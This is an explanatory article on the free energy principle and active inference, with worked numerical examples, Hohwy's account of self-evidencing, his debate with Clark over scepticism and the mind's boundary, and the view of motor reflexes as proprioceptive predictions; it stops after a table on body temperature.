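# Self-Evidencing, Circular Causation and Agency in Active Inference

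## What the free energy principle says

The free energy principle is a mathematical description of things that stay distinct from their surroundings. According to the principle, an observer can describe any such thing as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the principle in the mid-2000s as an account of brain function, and he and his collaborators have since extended it to cells, organisms and physical systems in general. Active inference is the accompanying account of behaviour, in which a system reduces the error in its predictions by revising its beliefs and by acting to change its input. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing agent*, calls such systems self-evidencing because the observations their model explains are also evidence for the model.

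Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, ask what a thing must do, given that it exists. Many theories in biology are instead about what a thing must do in order to exist. Friston and colleagues' answer uses a few ideas from statistics.

### Models, surprisal and free energy

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. It is the product of a prior, which gives the probability of each hidden cause before any observation, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation given a particular cause.

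Suppose a cell is in a fluid that is either rich or poor in food, and a model assigns each possibility a prior probability of 0.5. A receptor on the cell's surface binds a food molecule with probability 0.8 in rich fluid and 0.2 in poor fluid. If the receptor binds one, the model's overall probability for that observation is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Statisticians call this number the model evidence, because a model does well if it gave a high probability to what happened. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the model evidence and does not refer to a feeling. Here it is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms), and it would be lower if the model evidence were higher.

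Bayes' rule then gives the exact posterior (the probability of each cause after the observation), which is 0.8 for rich fluid and 0.2 for poor. This calculation can be done by hand with two hidden states, but it quickly becomes impossible in larger models. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a model with 80 parameters that can each take 10 values, where the evidence is a sum of 10⁸⁰ terms.

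Variational methods avoid that sum. They start from some candidate beliefs, written q, and improve them by lowering a quantity that is easier to compute. ("Belief" here means a probability distribution and implies no thinking.) The quantity is variational free energy. For a hidden cause h and an observation o,

F = D[ q(h) ‖ p(h | o) ] − ln p(o)

or in words, free energy = divergence from the exact posterior + surprisal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. So free energy is never smaller than surprisal and equals it when the beliefs match the exact posterior. The formula looks useless at first, because it contains the very posterior that nobody can compute. But F is also equal to the average, under q, of ln q(h) − ln p(h, o), and that expression needs only the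 candidate beliefs and the model.

In the example, suppose the beliefs stay at 0.5 and 0.5 after the receptor has bound its molecule. The joint probabilities are 0.4 for "rich, and binds" and 0.1 for "poor, and binds", so F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.916. This exceeds the surprisal by 0.223, which is the divergence. If the beliefs move to 0.8 and 0.2, free energy falls to 0.693, the lowest value any beliefs can give.

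Free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far the beliefs have moved from the prior, and accuracy measures how well they account for the observation. With beliefs at 0.5 and 0.5, complexity is zero and the whole 0.916 is inaccuracy. At the exact posterior, complexity rises to 0.193 but inaccuracy drops to 0.500. A change of belief lowers free energy if it increases accuracy by more than it increases complexity.

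The name "free energy" comes from physics because the formula has the form of an energy minus an entropy. Friston and colleagues point out that it differs from thermodynamic free energy. The entropy in the formula is that of the beliefs about the outside, and the entropy of the system's own internal states usually falls as the system minimises free energy.

### The Markov blanket and the four kinds of state

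The example assumed a boundary between the cell and the fluid. Under the principle, this boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of states given which the system's internal and external states are statistically independent. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) defines a thing as something with internal states that a Markov blanket separates from everything else. This literature calls any such thing a "particle", whatever its size, so a cell and a person are both particles.

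The blanket has two parts, sensory states and active states, which makes four kinds of state in all. Friston and colleagues illustrate them with a single cell.

| Kind of state | In the cell | What can influence it directly |
|---|---|---|
| External | the surrounding fluid | external, sensory and active states |
| Sensory | the surface membrane | external, sensory and active states |
| Active | actin filaments, the protein fibres that move the cell | sensory, active and internal states |
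| Internal | the chemistry inside the cell | sensory, active and internal states |

In the table, external states have no direct effect on active or internal states, and internal states have no direct effect on sensory or external ones. The fluid affects the cell's chemistry only through the membrane, and the chemistry affects the fluid only through the filaments. Someone who knew the starting conditions and the full history of the membrane and filaments would therefore learn nothing more about the fluid by looking inside the cell. Food in the fluid and chemistry in the cell still go up and down together, because the blanket connects them.

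De Vries sets out a derivation of why a thing with a blanket lowers its surprisal, which here measures how improbable its own states are, given the kind of thing it is. The derivation begins with an equation of motion in which every state changes through a regular flow plus random noise. It then assumes a steady state, in which the probability of each possible state stays constant over the period of interest. A surviving cell is roughly like this, since its acidity varies within a narrow range. Noise alone would spread the states out, so a constant distribution needs a flow that carries the system back from improbable states towards probable ones. (Another part of the flow circulates among equally probable states and leaves the distribution unchanged.) With the blanket, the active and internal states respond to the outside only through the sensory states, and they drift on average towards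 lower surprisal.

Friston and colleagues call the principle "(almost) tautological", and the derivation supports this, because the tendency to return to characteristic states is built into the assumption that the thing lasts. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) presents a newer version that works with the probabilities of whole trajectories and doesn't assume a steady state, but it still starts from a thing with a Markov blanket.

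Describing this as inference takes a further step. Because internal and external states vary together, one can pair each typical internal state with a probability distribution over external states and read the internal state as encoding that distribution. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), a computational test on patterns in a simulated chemical reaction, treats the blanket as necessary but not sufficient for this reading, because a smooth map must also link the expected internal state to the expected external state. De Vries remarks that the dynamics do not require the inferential reading. Critics dispute whether blankets are boundaries in nature or parts of a description.

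### Two ways to reduce free energy

Free energy is divergence plus surprisal, and a system can reduce either term. Perception reduces the divergence by revising beliefs. In the example, perception can lower free energy only to 0.693, because the receptor has already bound its molecule and the model gave that event a probability of 0.5. To lower free energy further without changing the model, the cell must act to get a different observation.

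If the model's prior for rich fluid is changed to 0.9, binding has a probability of 0.74 and a surprisal of 0.301, while an empty receptor has a probability of 0.26 and a surprisal of 1.347. A cell with an empty receptor can't reduce its free energy below 1.347, even if it revises its beliefs about the fluid exactly by Bayes' rule. If its filaments carry it somewhere richer and the receptor binds, its free energy can fall to 0.301. The prior then works like a goal, because the cell ends up in the rich fluid to which its model assigned a high probability.

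When free energy is split into complexity and accuracy, action affects only accuracy. Complexity depends on the beliefs and the prior, and Friston and colleagues note that it does not depend on the active states. Their active particles therefore look as if they were trying to fulfil their own predictions.

In the physics derivation from steady states, Friston and colleagues define the encoded beliefs as the exact posterior, so the divergence is zero and free energy equals surprisal. In a simulation, or in a theory of how a brain computes, the beliefs are usually approximate and perception consists of reducing the divergence. Readers have to check which case the phrase "minimises free energy" refers to, because inference can reduce the divergence only when the beliefs are approximate.

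### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores beliefs about an observation that has already arrived. Planning concerns observations that have not, and for this active inference uses expected free energy, a score for future courses of action. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, write it in two forms and prove them equal. Let π be a plan and c(o) a distribution that gives high probability to preferred observations. One form is

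G(π) = D[ q(o | π) ‖ c(o) ] + E[ H[ p(o | h) ] ]

where E means "the average expected under the plan" and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The divergence is the risk: how far the observations that the plan would bring differ from the preferred ones. The entropy term is the ambiguity: how uncertain the observations would remain even if one knew the hidden state. The other form is

G(π) = E[ −ln c(o) ] − E[ D[ q(h | o, π) ‖ q(h | π) ] ]

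or expected cost minus expected information gain. An observation costs more the less preferred it is, and information gain is the amount by which observations would change beliefs about the hidden state.

van Oostrum and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. An agent starts in the centre. One of the two arms holds a reward, and the agent does not know which. Entering the correct arm yields the reward with probability 0.98, entering the wrong arm yields a loss with the same probability, and in either case the agent cannot leave again. A fourth place, the cue location, holds a signal that shows for certain where the reward is; anywhere else the signal is a coin toss. The preferences for reward, nothing and loss stand in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. For the first move these numbers give the following scores in nats, leaving out a constant that every move shares.

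| First move | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cue | 1.10 | 0 | 1.79 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Enter either arm | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.94 | 0.60 | 1.34 |
| Stay in the centre | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 |

Going to the cue scores best, although it brings no reward. An agent that minimised risk alone would gamble on an arm. One that minimised expected cost alone would have no reason to prefer the cue to the centre, since the two differ only in what the agent would learn. After reading the signal, the agent has nothing left to learn, so staying at the cue scores 1.79 and entering the arm it indicates scores better, at 1.41. One formula thus produces both curiosity and reward-seeking, with no separate bonus for exploration. The agent draws a plan at random, with probability proportional to e^(−G), so better-scoring plans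 are more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. Based only on the first-move scores in the table, it would go to the cue about a third of the time and enter one or other of the arms about half the time.

Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, but Friston and colleagues state that expected free energy is not a bound, so it is not simply variational free energy applied to the future. Definitions of expected free energy also vary, and some authors, including de Vries, measure risk over hidden states instead of observations. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) shows that, if the likelihoods agree, this version is only an upper bound on the one given here.

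Accounts also differ on where preferences come from. Van Oostrum and colleagues give the agent a preference distribution that is separate from its generative model. Friston and colleagues place preferences inside the model, as priors over what the particle will sense, so what a system prefers is the same as what it expects of itself. This difference may matter little to someone building a robot, but it matters much more when asking whether a system has goals of its own, because in Friston and colleagues' account any system with characteristic states automatically has preferences.

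### The principle and the theories that use it

Defenders of the free energy principle treat it as mathematics. Friston and colleagues compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action in mechanics, from which physicists derive equations of motion. Least action gives a ball's trajectory only when combined with facts about that ball. They argue that observation likewise cannot falsify the free energy principle as mathematics, and that a theory is falsifiable only once someone commits to a specific generative model for a specific system. Hohwy also regards the principle as a priori.

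A process theory makes such a commitment by proposing that a particular system, usually a brain, reduces free energy by a particular mechanism. The best known is predictive coding, in which higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels and receive prediction errors in return. Friston describes in *The Physics of 'As If'* how predictive coding follows from the principle under three simplifying approximations, among them the Laplace approximation, which gives beliefs the shape of a bell curve. Experiments can test whether brains satisfy these approximations.

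Simulations show what a specific model adds to the principle. In one that Friston and colleagues report, an agent makes eight eye movements over a picture of a face to work out whether it is upright, inverted or rotated. The agent picks each movement by expected free energy. It grows more confident in the right answer, and it tends not to look again at places it has just inspected, because it would learn nothing more there. People do the same, which psychologists call inhibition of return. The match supports this model of eye movements, but a mismatch would have counted against only the model, not the free energy principle.

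That immunity has a drawback, which *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) explains. The principle makes different claims under different sets of assumptions, so judging it as a theory requires looking at particular implementations. Hohwy finds the signs for these promising but concedes that "the empirical jury is still out". A successful process theory is evidence about the system it describes, but not about everything with a Markov blanket.

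The question of agency arises because the terms "belief", "preference" and "action" apply to a cell, a person and, with only slight stretching, a thermostat. Either all three are agents to some degree, or agency requires more than a loop in which a system's predictions guide actions that make those predictions come true.

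## Self-evidencing: when an explained observation supports the explanation

The term "self-evidencing" comes from the philosophy of science. In 1965 the philosopher Carl Hempel applied it to explanations for which the occurrence of the explained event is an "indispensable part of the only available evidential support". For example, the expansion of the universe explains why the light of certain stars is redder than it would otherwise be, and this red shift is a core part of the reason for believing that the universe expands. Hempel thought that every explanation is self-evidencing to some degree.

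In *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), Hohwy argues that brains work by this pattern, which he calls an explanatory-evidentiary circle. A brain's hypotheses explain its sensory input, and that input is the evidence for the hypotheses. Hohwy concludes that the input is also evidence that the agent exists. The argument for the circle is strong, but the inference to the agent's existence is much weaker.

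### A footprint in the snow

Hohwy adapts an example from Peter Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2004). A householder looks out one morning and sees an unexpected footprint in the snow. The best explanation she can find is that a burglar has been there, so she comes to believe it. If someone asks her why she believes it, she points to the footprint.

Some numbers help to show why this is respectable. Suppose that before looking out she gives a burglar a probability of 0.01. A burglar would leave a visible print half the time, and without a burglar a print would appear with probability 0.005. The overall probability of a print is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of a burglar to 0.005/0.00995, or about 0.50. The burglar explains the print in the sense that the print is a hundred times more probable with a burglar than without one, and the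 same ratio raises her belief in the burglar. If she had never seen the print, she would still give a burglar a probability of 0.01, which is why Hempel calls such evidence indispensable.

The circle becomes vicious if she uses the print twice. Having reached 0.50, she might reason that a burglar has probably been there, that a print is what one would then expect, and that the print therefore confirms it. If she applies Bayes' rule to the same print again, with 0.50 as the new prior, she gets about 0.99. She is then nearly certain, although she has learnt nothing new. A second print one stride further on would add little, because anyone who leaves one print usually leaves the next. An old posterior can serve as a new prior only for an observation that adds information of its own.

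Hempel and Lipton both noticed another way for the circle to fail. Suppose a neighbour suggests that hoaxers left the print to make her believe in burglars. She can't reply that a burglar has probably been there, so there is no need to suppose hoaxers, because her only reason to believe in the burglar is the print, whose origin the neighbour is questioning. The table gives hoaxers the same prior as burglars and the same chance of leaving a print. Its last column adds a forced lock, which has probability 0.4 if there was a burglar and 0.004 otherwise.

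| What happened | Prior | Probability of a print | After the print | After the forced lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Hoaxer | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The print raises the probability of a burglar and the probability of a hoaxer equally. Her earlier figure of 0.50 assumed there were no hoaxers, so she can't use it to rule them out. The forced lock does settle the matter, because hoaxers rarely force locks. To answer the neighbour, she needs evidence from outside the circle, and she can usually find some elsewhere in the house.

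Hohwy describes the neighbour's worry as a doubt about whether the evidence occurred. Strictly speaking, the mark in the snow is there whichever explanation is true, and only its cause is in doubt. Similarly, the activity in a brain's sensory organs certainly occurs, but the brain can be wrong about what caused it.

### From explained input to an existing agent

Hohwy's paper assumes prediction error minimisation, the theory that the brain does nothing except reduce the mismatch between the input it predicts and the input it gets. On this theory, perception is a kind of inference to the best explanation, in which the winning hypothesis about the world is the one with the highest posterior probability. A larger generative model generates particular hypotheses, such as "a burglar has been here", and evidence for this model accumulates over time.

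1. By explaining its sensory input, a model increases the evidence for itself.
2. The agent is the model.
3. So explained input is evidence that the agent exists.

The premise about model evidence is nearly right, but it conflates bringing free energy closer to the surprisal with lowering the surprisal itself. As the cell example showed, finding the best explanation reduces free energy to the surprisal but does not change the surprisal. Model evidence rises only if the model changes, as in learning, or if the system acts and gets a different observation. Hohwy makes a similar distinction in a note to the paper. Good perception alone therefore gives a brain a better estimate of the evidence for its model without increasing that evidence.

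Support for a model also depends on the rival it is compared with, so a probability of 0.74 for binding can't by itself show that binding supports the model that predicts it. The cell with a prior of 0.9 for rich fluid gives binding that probability, and the cell with an even prior gives it 0.5. A bound receptor therefore favours the model with the 0.9 prior by about 1.5 to 1, and an empty one favours the model with the even prior by about 1.9 to 1. When the hypothesis is that an agent exists, the rival has to be that it doesn't, which causes problems later.

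In 2016, Hohwy relied on a sentence of Friston's that treats the identity of agent and model as a condition. It says that a creature that minimises surprise gathers as much evidence as it can that it exists, "if we regard the agent as a model of its world". Hohwy's *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017) argues for the identity. Hohwy reasons that, under the free energy principle, models act on the basis of what they represent and persist because they do so. Something that acts, represents and persists is an agent "at least in a rudimentary sense". He adds that no further agent adjusts the model, because the adjustments happen below the level of the person. Hohwy admits that equating the agent with the model is "somewhat challenging" and may need support from the theory of self-organisation.

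The premise that an agent is a generative model has a problem, because a generative model is a probability distribution, and a distribution doesn't act or die. A nervous system does, and it may encode a distribution. Suppose a cell divides into two cells that encode exactly the same distribution, and then one of them dies. There is only one distribution throughout, even though the number of cells changes. The agent must therefore be the physical thing that carries the model, whereas model evidence is a property of the distribution. One could repair the premise by taking "model" in a physical sense, like an architect's scale model, so that an agent is a thing whose states encode a generative model. That seems defensible, but evidence for the encoded model is then no longer automatically evidence for the thing that encodes it.

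The wording in *The self-evidencing agent* leaves another gap. Hohwy equates the internal model with the agent on the ground that an agent, if it exists, must be a self-evidencing model. But the two are identical only if every self-evidencing model is also an agent, which is disputed for cells and thermostats.

The conclusion about existence has a separate problem, because an observation that fits a creature's model badly is a reason to think the model is wrong but hardly a reason to think the creature is absent. A weather forecast that turns out wrong is likewise still a forecast. From the creature's own point of view, any observation proves that it exists, because otherwise it would have no observations. A fish on a riverbank receives input that its model makes extremely improbable, yet it has as much proof of its existence as a fish in the river. Model evidence can't be the same thing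 as this proof, because only model evidence comes in degrees.

The two fish do differ in how long they will last. Hohwy himself says that the agent would not exist unless the input it explains away occurred. This is plausible as a claim about what keeps an organism alive, since a creature whose input keeps departing from its predictions is probably somewhere its kind doesn't survive. Such stability can also be evidence for an observer. A biologist who watches a speck hold its acidity within a narrow range has some reason to think it is a living cell.

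But this version works only if the observations that the model makes probable are the ones on which survival depends. The free energy principle supplies that link through its account of characteristic states, while Hempel's notion does not. The link can also fail for a while. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so someone who breathes it while asleep may receive very little surprising input. Hohwy would reply that prediction error has to stay low on average over the long run, and that a dead brain no longer minimises it. That is fair, but it means that survival is the test of a successful model, and the explained input is not independent evidence that the organism will survive.

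### The evidentiary boundary

Hohwy also draws the idea of an evidentiary boundary from the hoaxer case. The boundary separates the evidence and the hypothesis that explains it from the causes of the evidence, which someone inside the circle can only infer. For a brain, the evidence is the activity of the sense organs, and Hohwy identifies the boundary with a Markov blanket. Any account based on prediction error has to specify such a boundary, because otherwise it is unclear whose prediction error is involved.

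Hohwy puts the brain and the sense organs inside the boundary and everything else outside, including the rest of the body. He does so because limbs, tools and other people interact in complicated ways before they affect the senses, so the brain needs a model of them to predict its input. A different boundary is possible in principle. The theory defines a mind by what its parts do, so a brain together with other equipment could form one system. But Hohwy doubts that any such combination minimises prediction error over the long run as well as the ordinary organism does.

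Hohwy's view therefore conflicts with the extended mind hypothesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In their best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory, and they argue that the notebook is part of his mind. Hohwy answers that the man's brain expects the notebook to be reliable and therefore trusts it about as much as other people trust their memories, but that the man still has to read the notebook and infer its contents. Placing the notebook inside a second, wider boundary would create a second explanatory-evidentiary circle. Since Hohwy takes the input to each circle as evidence for an agent, one organism would then contain two overlapping agents.

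Hohwy counts this as a problem for the extended mind. It could equally be a problem for equating agents with models, because that equation turns an extra boundary into an extra agent. Equating the two also has an odd result for the boundary Hohwy prefers. If the agent is the model, and the model stops at the sense organs, then a person's hands are part of the world the agent acts on, not part of the agent.

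Hohwy argues that this boundary leads to scepticism. The householder could check the lock, but a brain can't check all of its sensory input against something else, since that would require us to "crawl outside of our own brains". It therefore can't rule out the possibility, familiar from Descartes, that an evil demon or a scientist produces all of that input. Hohwy holds that Bayesian inference entails this scepticism, and that anyone who rejects the scepticism must also reject the Bayesian theory of the brain.

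How much scepticism follows depends on what justification requires. If the demon would produce exactly the input that the ordinary world would, then no observation changes the ratio between the two hypotheses. No evidence can count against the demon, but a demon hypothesis that starts with a probability of one in a million also stays there. *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* draws a stronger conclusion, that no perceptual belief is justified, because the evidence can't exclude its being false. Bayes' rule doesn't imply this. At a probability of 0.98, the householder hasn't excluded hoaxers, but she has good reason to call the police. Hohwy needs the extra premise that a belief is justified only if the evidence excludes every alternative, and this fits badly with a theory in which all belief comes in degrees. A real but smaller problem remains, because nothing in the evidence can justify giving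 the demon a low prior in the first place.

### Clark's reply and Hohwy's answer

Clark accepts much the same theory of the brain but rejects the idea that the senses cut the mind off from the world. In 2013, Clark argued that what people perceive is "(precisely) the world", and that unconscious inference is how they perceive it. Similarly, someone talking to a friend by telephone hears the friend, even though the sound goes through a good deal of signal processing first.

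Hohwy replies that fast or complex inference is still inference. A crude system with few levels of processing, which barely tracks one feature of its surroundings, is cut off from them in exactly the same sense as a human brain. Hohwy also compares perception to measuring rainfall, where having some samples and their mean is very different from having the rain. Finally, evidence for the agent exists only relative to a boundary, so softening the boundary would weaken the evidence that the agent exists.

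The last of these replies depends on the argument from evidence to existence, so it has the same weaknesses. The comparison with rainfall shows that a model differs from what it models, which Clark doesn't deny. Clark can say that people use the gauge to find out about the rain. *Direct Perception and the Predictive Mind* argues that perceptual "directness" has several senses, which supporters of predictive theories should separate before drawing conclusions about knowledge. Perception could be indirect because it requires inference, and still be direct because its object is the world and not an inner picture. In *Of Bayes and Bullets*, Anderson similarly traces the internalist conclusion to the model of perception that Hohwy adopts, and argues that predictive processing is compatible with other models.

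Some writers outside Hohwy's camp also disagree with Clark. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* argues that, if predictive theories are right, many apparent cases of perception are "veridical hallucinations", experiences that match the world without arising from it in the right way. The argument assumes that an object must help produce an experience of it, not merely make a difference to that experience. Clark's position is safer if making a difference is enough.

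Clark's later work moves the dispute to how the brain guides action. Clark's *Radical predictive processing* (2015) contrasts a brain that builds an inner model rich enough to "throw away the world" with one that tends to use strategies that involve movement and need little computation. In one of Clark's examples, a baseball player running to catch a high ball could work out where it will land, but it is simpler to run so that the ball seems to move at a steady speed, which brings the player to the right place. Clark's *Busting out* (2016) then argues that predictive brains do not imply minds confined to the skull, because such brains can be parts of larger cognitive circuits. Clark also considers scepticism a distraction, because theories that tie the mind to the body and its surroundings are unlikely to escape it either.

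In his 2017 paper, Hohwy is sympathetic to that last point and agrees that the richness of inner models is a separate matter from scepticism. He defines internalism as the view that all perceptual and cognitive processing happens within the Markov blanket, and by this definition he counts Clark as an internalist too. The two philosophers are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, but they still disagree about how detailed the brain's models are and where the mind's boundary lies. Experiments can address the first question but may not settle the second, because it also depends on what one wants to count as a mind.

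### What a demon would have to do

Hohwy argues that action doesn't remove the sceptical problem. Some philosophers have hoped it would, since a creature that pushes and pulls at its surroundings seems to be in touch with them. Hohwy uses a thought experiment from Hans Reichenbach, in which an observer is locked in a cube with translucent walls. Five birds outside cast shadows on one wall, and mirrors throw a second set of shadows from the same birds onto another, so the observer sees ten shadows. Because the two sets move together, Reichenbach thought the observer could infer a common cause outside the cube. Elliott Sober objected that this inference assumes a common cause is more probable than a coincidence, and recommended intervening instead.

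If the observer does something that frightens the birds and both sets of shadows scatter, the observer learns something that watching alone could not have revealed. Hohwy accepts that action is valuable in this way. But a demon controlling the walls could also scatter all ten shadows, and the observer would see no difference.

Action does require the demon to respond, however. If the agent predicts the feeling of a raised arm and acts to bring it about, the demon has to supply that feeling at the right moment. If it regularly fails to, prediction error builds up and the agent eventually dies. A demon that wants to keep its victim must therefore change its own states in step with the victim's actions. Hohwy compares the pair to two pendulum clocks that Christiaan Huygens described in the seventeenth century, which hung from the same beam and came to swing together.

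Hohwy concludes from this that the agent can know the pattern of causes, though not what the causes are in themselves. With all the names removed, the agent's model is a set of claims such as "there is something that tends to go up when a certain other thing is near, and that goes up less often when a third thing is resting on it". Arms, friends and heavy objects fit this description in the ordinary world, and parts of the demon's machinery fit it in the demon's world, so the agent is right about the pattern in either case. By contrast, a system that only watched could keep changing its model to suit whatever input arrived, without anything outside having to respond to it.

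Hohwy's *A metaphysics for predictive processing* (2025) defends a general position of this kind, called structural realism. The philosopher Tobias Schlicht had argued that predictive processing is committed to Kant's idealism, the view that the world as people know it depends partly on the mind. Hohwy answers that perceptual inference can reveal the real structure of the world. He credits Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, with anticipating this idea in response to Kant.

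The argument works only because Hohwy sets some demons aside. One is a lucky demon that ignores the agent's actions and happens to guess the right input every time. Another knows the laws of nature perfectly and has arranged the starting conditions in advance. Hohwy also sets aside a solipsistic case, in which the agent's active states affect its sensory states with nothing in between. An agent can't detect these cases any more than it can detect an ordinary demon. If failing to exclude an ordinary demon means people don't know they have arms, then failing to exclude a lucky demon means they don't know the structure of the world either. If an agent may ignore the lucky demon and the other cases because they are far-fetched, it may ignore the ordinary demon for the same reason, and then people can know they have arms.

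### What the 2026 book changes

The 2016 paper started from an empirical theory of the brain, for which Hohwy saw mounting evidence. *The self-evidencing agent* (MIT Press, 2026) instead develops self-evidencing a priori, from conceptual analysis and the mathematics of the free energy principle. On this approach, the idea covers anything that organises itself, so Hohwy accepts that it would make no sense to say that some organisms evolved self-evidencing and others did not. In *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy adds that self-evidencing is not sufficient for consciousness, since systems without consciousness also do it.

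The change also affects the argument about existence. The book begins by analysing what it is for something to exist. If to exist is to keep to the states that one's model makes probable, then anything that exists has, by definition, input that its model explains, and the stranded fish is on its way to not existing. This closes the gap in the argument, but the argument now depends on the definition. Someone who thinks of existence as all or nothing has no reason to accept that definition, and experiments on brains can't support it because the claim is no longer about brains in particular.

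Hohwy's case for adopting the framework rests largely on what he calls self-supervision. An organism has no teacher to label its input, so a theory of how it perceives and decides should describe something it could do with only its own states and senses. Free energy meets this requirement because computing it requires only the organism's beliefs, its model and the observation. This is a good reason to prefer free energy to theories that implicitly require a teacher, but a weaker reason to prefer it to every other quantity that a system could compute from the same materials.

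The book also explains that the "self" in "self-evidencing" refers primarily to the circular process in which a model explains an observation that becomes evidence for the same model. A system can therefore be self-evidencing without having a self or any notion of one, and Hohwy treats selves separately, as one part of the larger model. The evidence doesn't have to be about who the system is, although the term can suggest that it does. The word "self" is also no reason to call such a system an agent.

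In a further chapter, Hohwy addresses the worry that a circular process would leave a system believing whatever suits it. He argues that accurate representation is compatible with a self-serving side to inference, and that self-evidencing puts us somewhere between "never being wrong and always being wrong". The cell shows how this could be. With a prior of 0.9 for rich fluid, its belief that the fluid is rich is 0.97 when the receptor is bound and 0.69 when it is empty, so the belief responds to the evidence. The belief is also biased towards what the cell needs, because with an even prior it would be 0.20 when the receptor is empty.

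Whether 0.69 is a mistake depends on how often the fluid around the cell is rich. If it is rich half the time, the optimistic cell is badly calibrated and will often be wrong. If the cell's own movements keep it in rich fluid nine-tenths of the time, the prior of 0.9 and the belief of 0.69 are both correct. Self-serving inference can therefore be accurate, but only if the system's actions make its optimism true.

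## How a prediction produces the input that confirms it

A cell that expects to be in rich fluid is right if its own movements keep it there. For that to happen, the expectation must physically affect whatever moves the cell. Active inference proposes that in animals with nervous systems, the brain predicts the bodily sensations a movement would bring, and reflexes then move the body until those sensations occur. This is circular causation, in which internal states drive action, action changes the world and the senses, and the senses change the internal states. Nothing in the loop causes itself, because each step happens slightly later than the one before.

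### From a predicted sensation to a movement

The relevant sensations are proprioceptive, which means that they carry information about the position and movement of the body's own parts. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, describe how the loop runs through the spinal cord. For someone about to bend an elbow, it goes like this:

1. The motor cortex sends a prediction down to the spinal cord about the length of the biceps and how fast that length is changing. The prediction fits a bent arm, so it is of a short muscle.
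2. Nerve fibres from the biceps carry the actual signal to the spinal cord. The arm is still straight, so the signal is that of a long muscle.
3. One of these inputs excites the receiving cell and the other inhibits it, which leaves the difference between them. This difference is the prediction error.
4. The error makes a motor neuron fire, and the biceps contracts.
5. The arm bends and the muscle sends a new signal. Once the signal matches the prediction, the two inputs cancel and the reflex stops pulling.

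A doctor who taps a tendon triggers the same kind of reflex by changing the sensation while the prediction stays the same. In a voluntary movement, by contrast, the prediction changes first.

"Prediction" is a slightly misleading word here. Parr and colleagues explain that it need not be about the future, since it is the signal expected under the model at the present moment. When the movement starts, the prediction is false. An engineer would call it a set point, a description Parr and colleagues accept.

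The usual alternative is that the brain sends motor commands. In optimal control theory, the brain starts from a goal, such as having a hand on a cup, and an "inverse model" computes the muscle commands that would achieve it. A separate forward model predicts the sensations those commands will produce. Active inference keeps the forward model and drops the inverse one. The brain specifies the sensations of having the hand on the cup, and reflexes produce the forces needed to get it there. If someone slips a weight into the hand, a command computed for an empty hand is too weak until feedback corrects it, but the reflex keeps the muscles pulling as long as the prediction error remains.

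A standard objection to this scheme is that signals from the hand are out of date by the time they arrive, and a loop that corrects old errors can overshoot. Parr and colleagues answer that the nervous system represents velocities and accelerations as well as positions, so it can extrapolate over a short delay.

Some anatomical evidence supports the proposal. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, point out that the pathways from the motor cortex to the spinal cord resemble the top-down connections in visual cortex, which on their theory carry predictions. They start in similar layers, spread out widely, and end on cells with a type of receptor that would be unexpected for a driving command. The motor cortex also has unusually few cells in the layer that receives ascending input in many other areas. Parr and colleagues take this to mean that the reflexes remove most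 of the error before it can reach the motor cortex. This evidence is only suggestive, since a pathway for commands might have the same layout for some other reason.

The contrast between motor commands and predictions may also be smaller than it sounds. Parr and colleagues write that "motor commands are proprioceptive predictions", and they regard most of the competing theories as largely compatible with their own. Everyone agrees that the brain sends a signal down and that reflexes matter. They disagree about whether the signal specifies muscle activity or a sensation, and whether the brain needs an inverse model to compute it.

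### What acting does to free energy

Body temperature makes the arithmetic easy, although animals regulate it by shivering and sweating instead of by a spinal reflex. Suppose that an animal's model expects a temperature of 37 °C, with a variance of 1, and that its sensor also has a variance of 1 and reads 35. Dropping constants, the free energy of a believed temperature b, given a reading r, is

F = ½ [ (b − 37)² / prior variance + (r − b)² / sensor variance ]

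If the animal can only revise its belief, F is lowest at 36, halfway between the expectation and the reading, where F = ½(1 + 1) = 1. Keeping the belief at the expected 37 or moving it all the way to the reading of 35 would give F = 2. If the animal shivers until the reading is 37, it can believe 37 and F = 0. Shivering removes the two-degree discrepancy, which revising the belief can only divide between the two terms.

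Precision is the inverse of variance, so it measures how much weight the model gives to a source of information. If the sensor's variance is 0.25, its precision is 4, compared with 1 for the prior. The best belief is then (37 + 4 × 35)/5 = 35.4.

| Sensor variance | Reading | Best belief | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 36 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 35.4 | 1.6 |
| Either | 37 | 37 | 0 |

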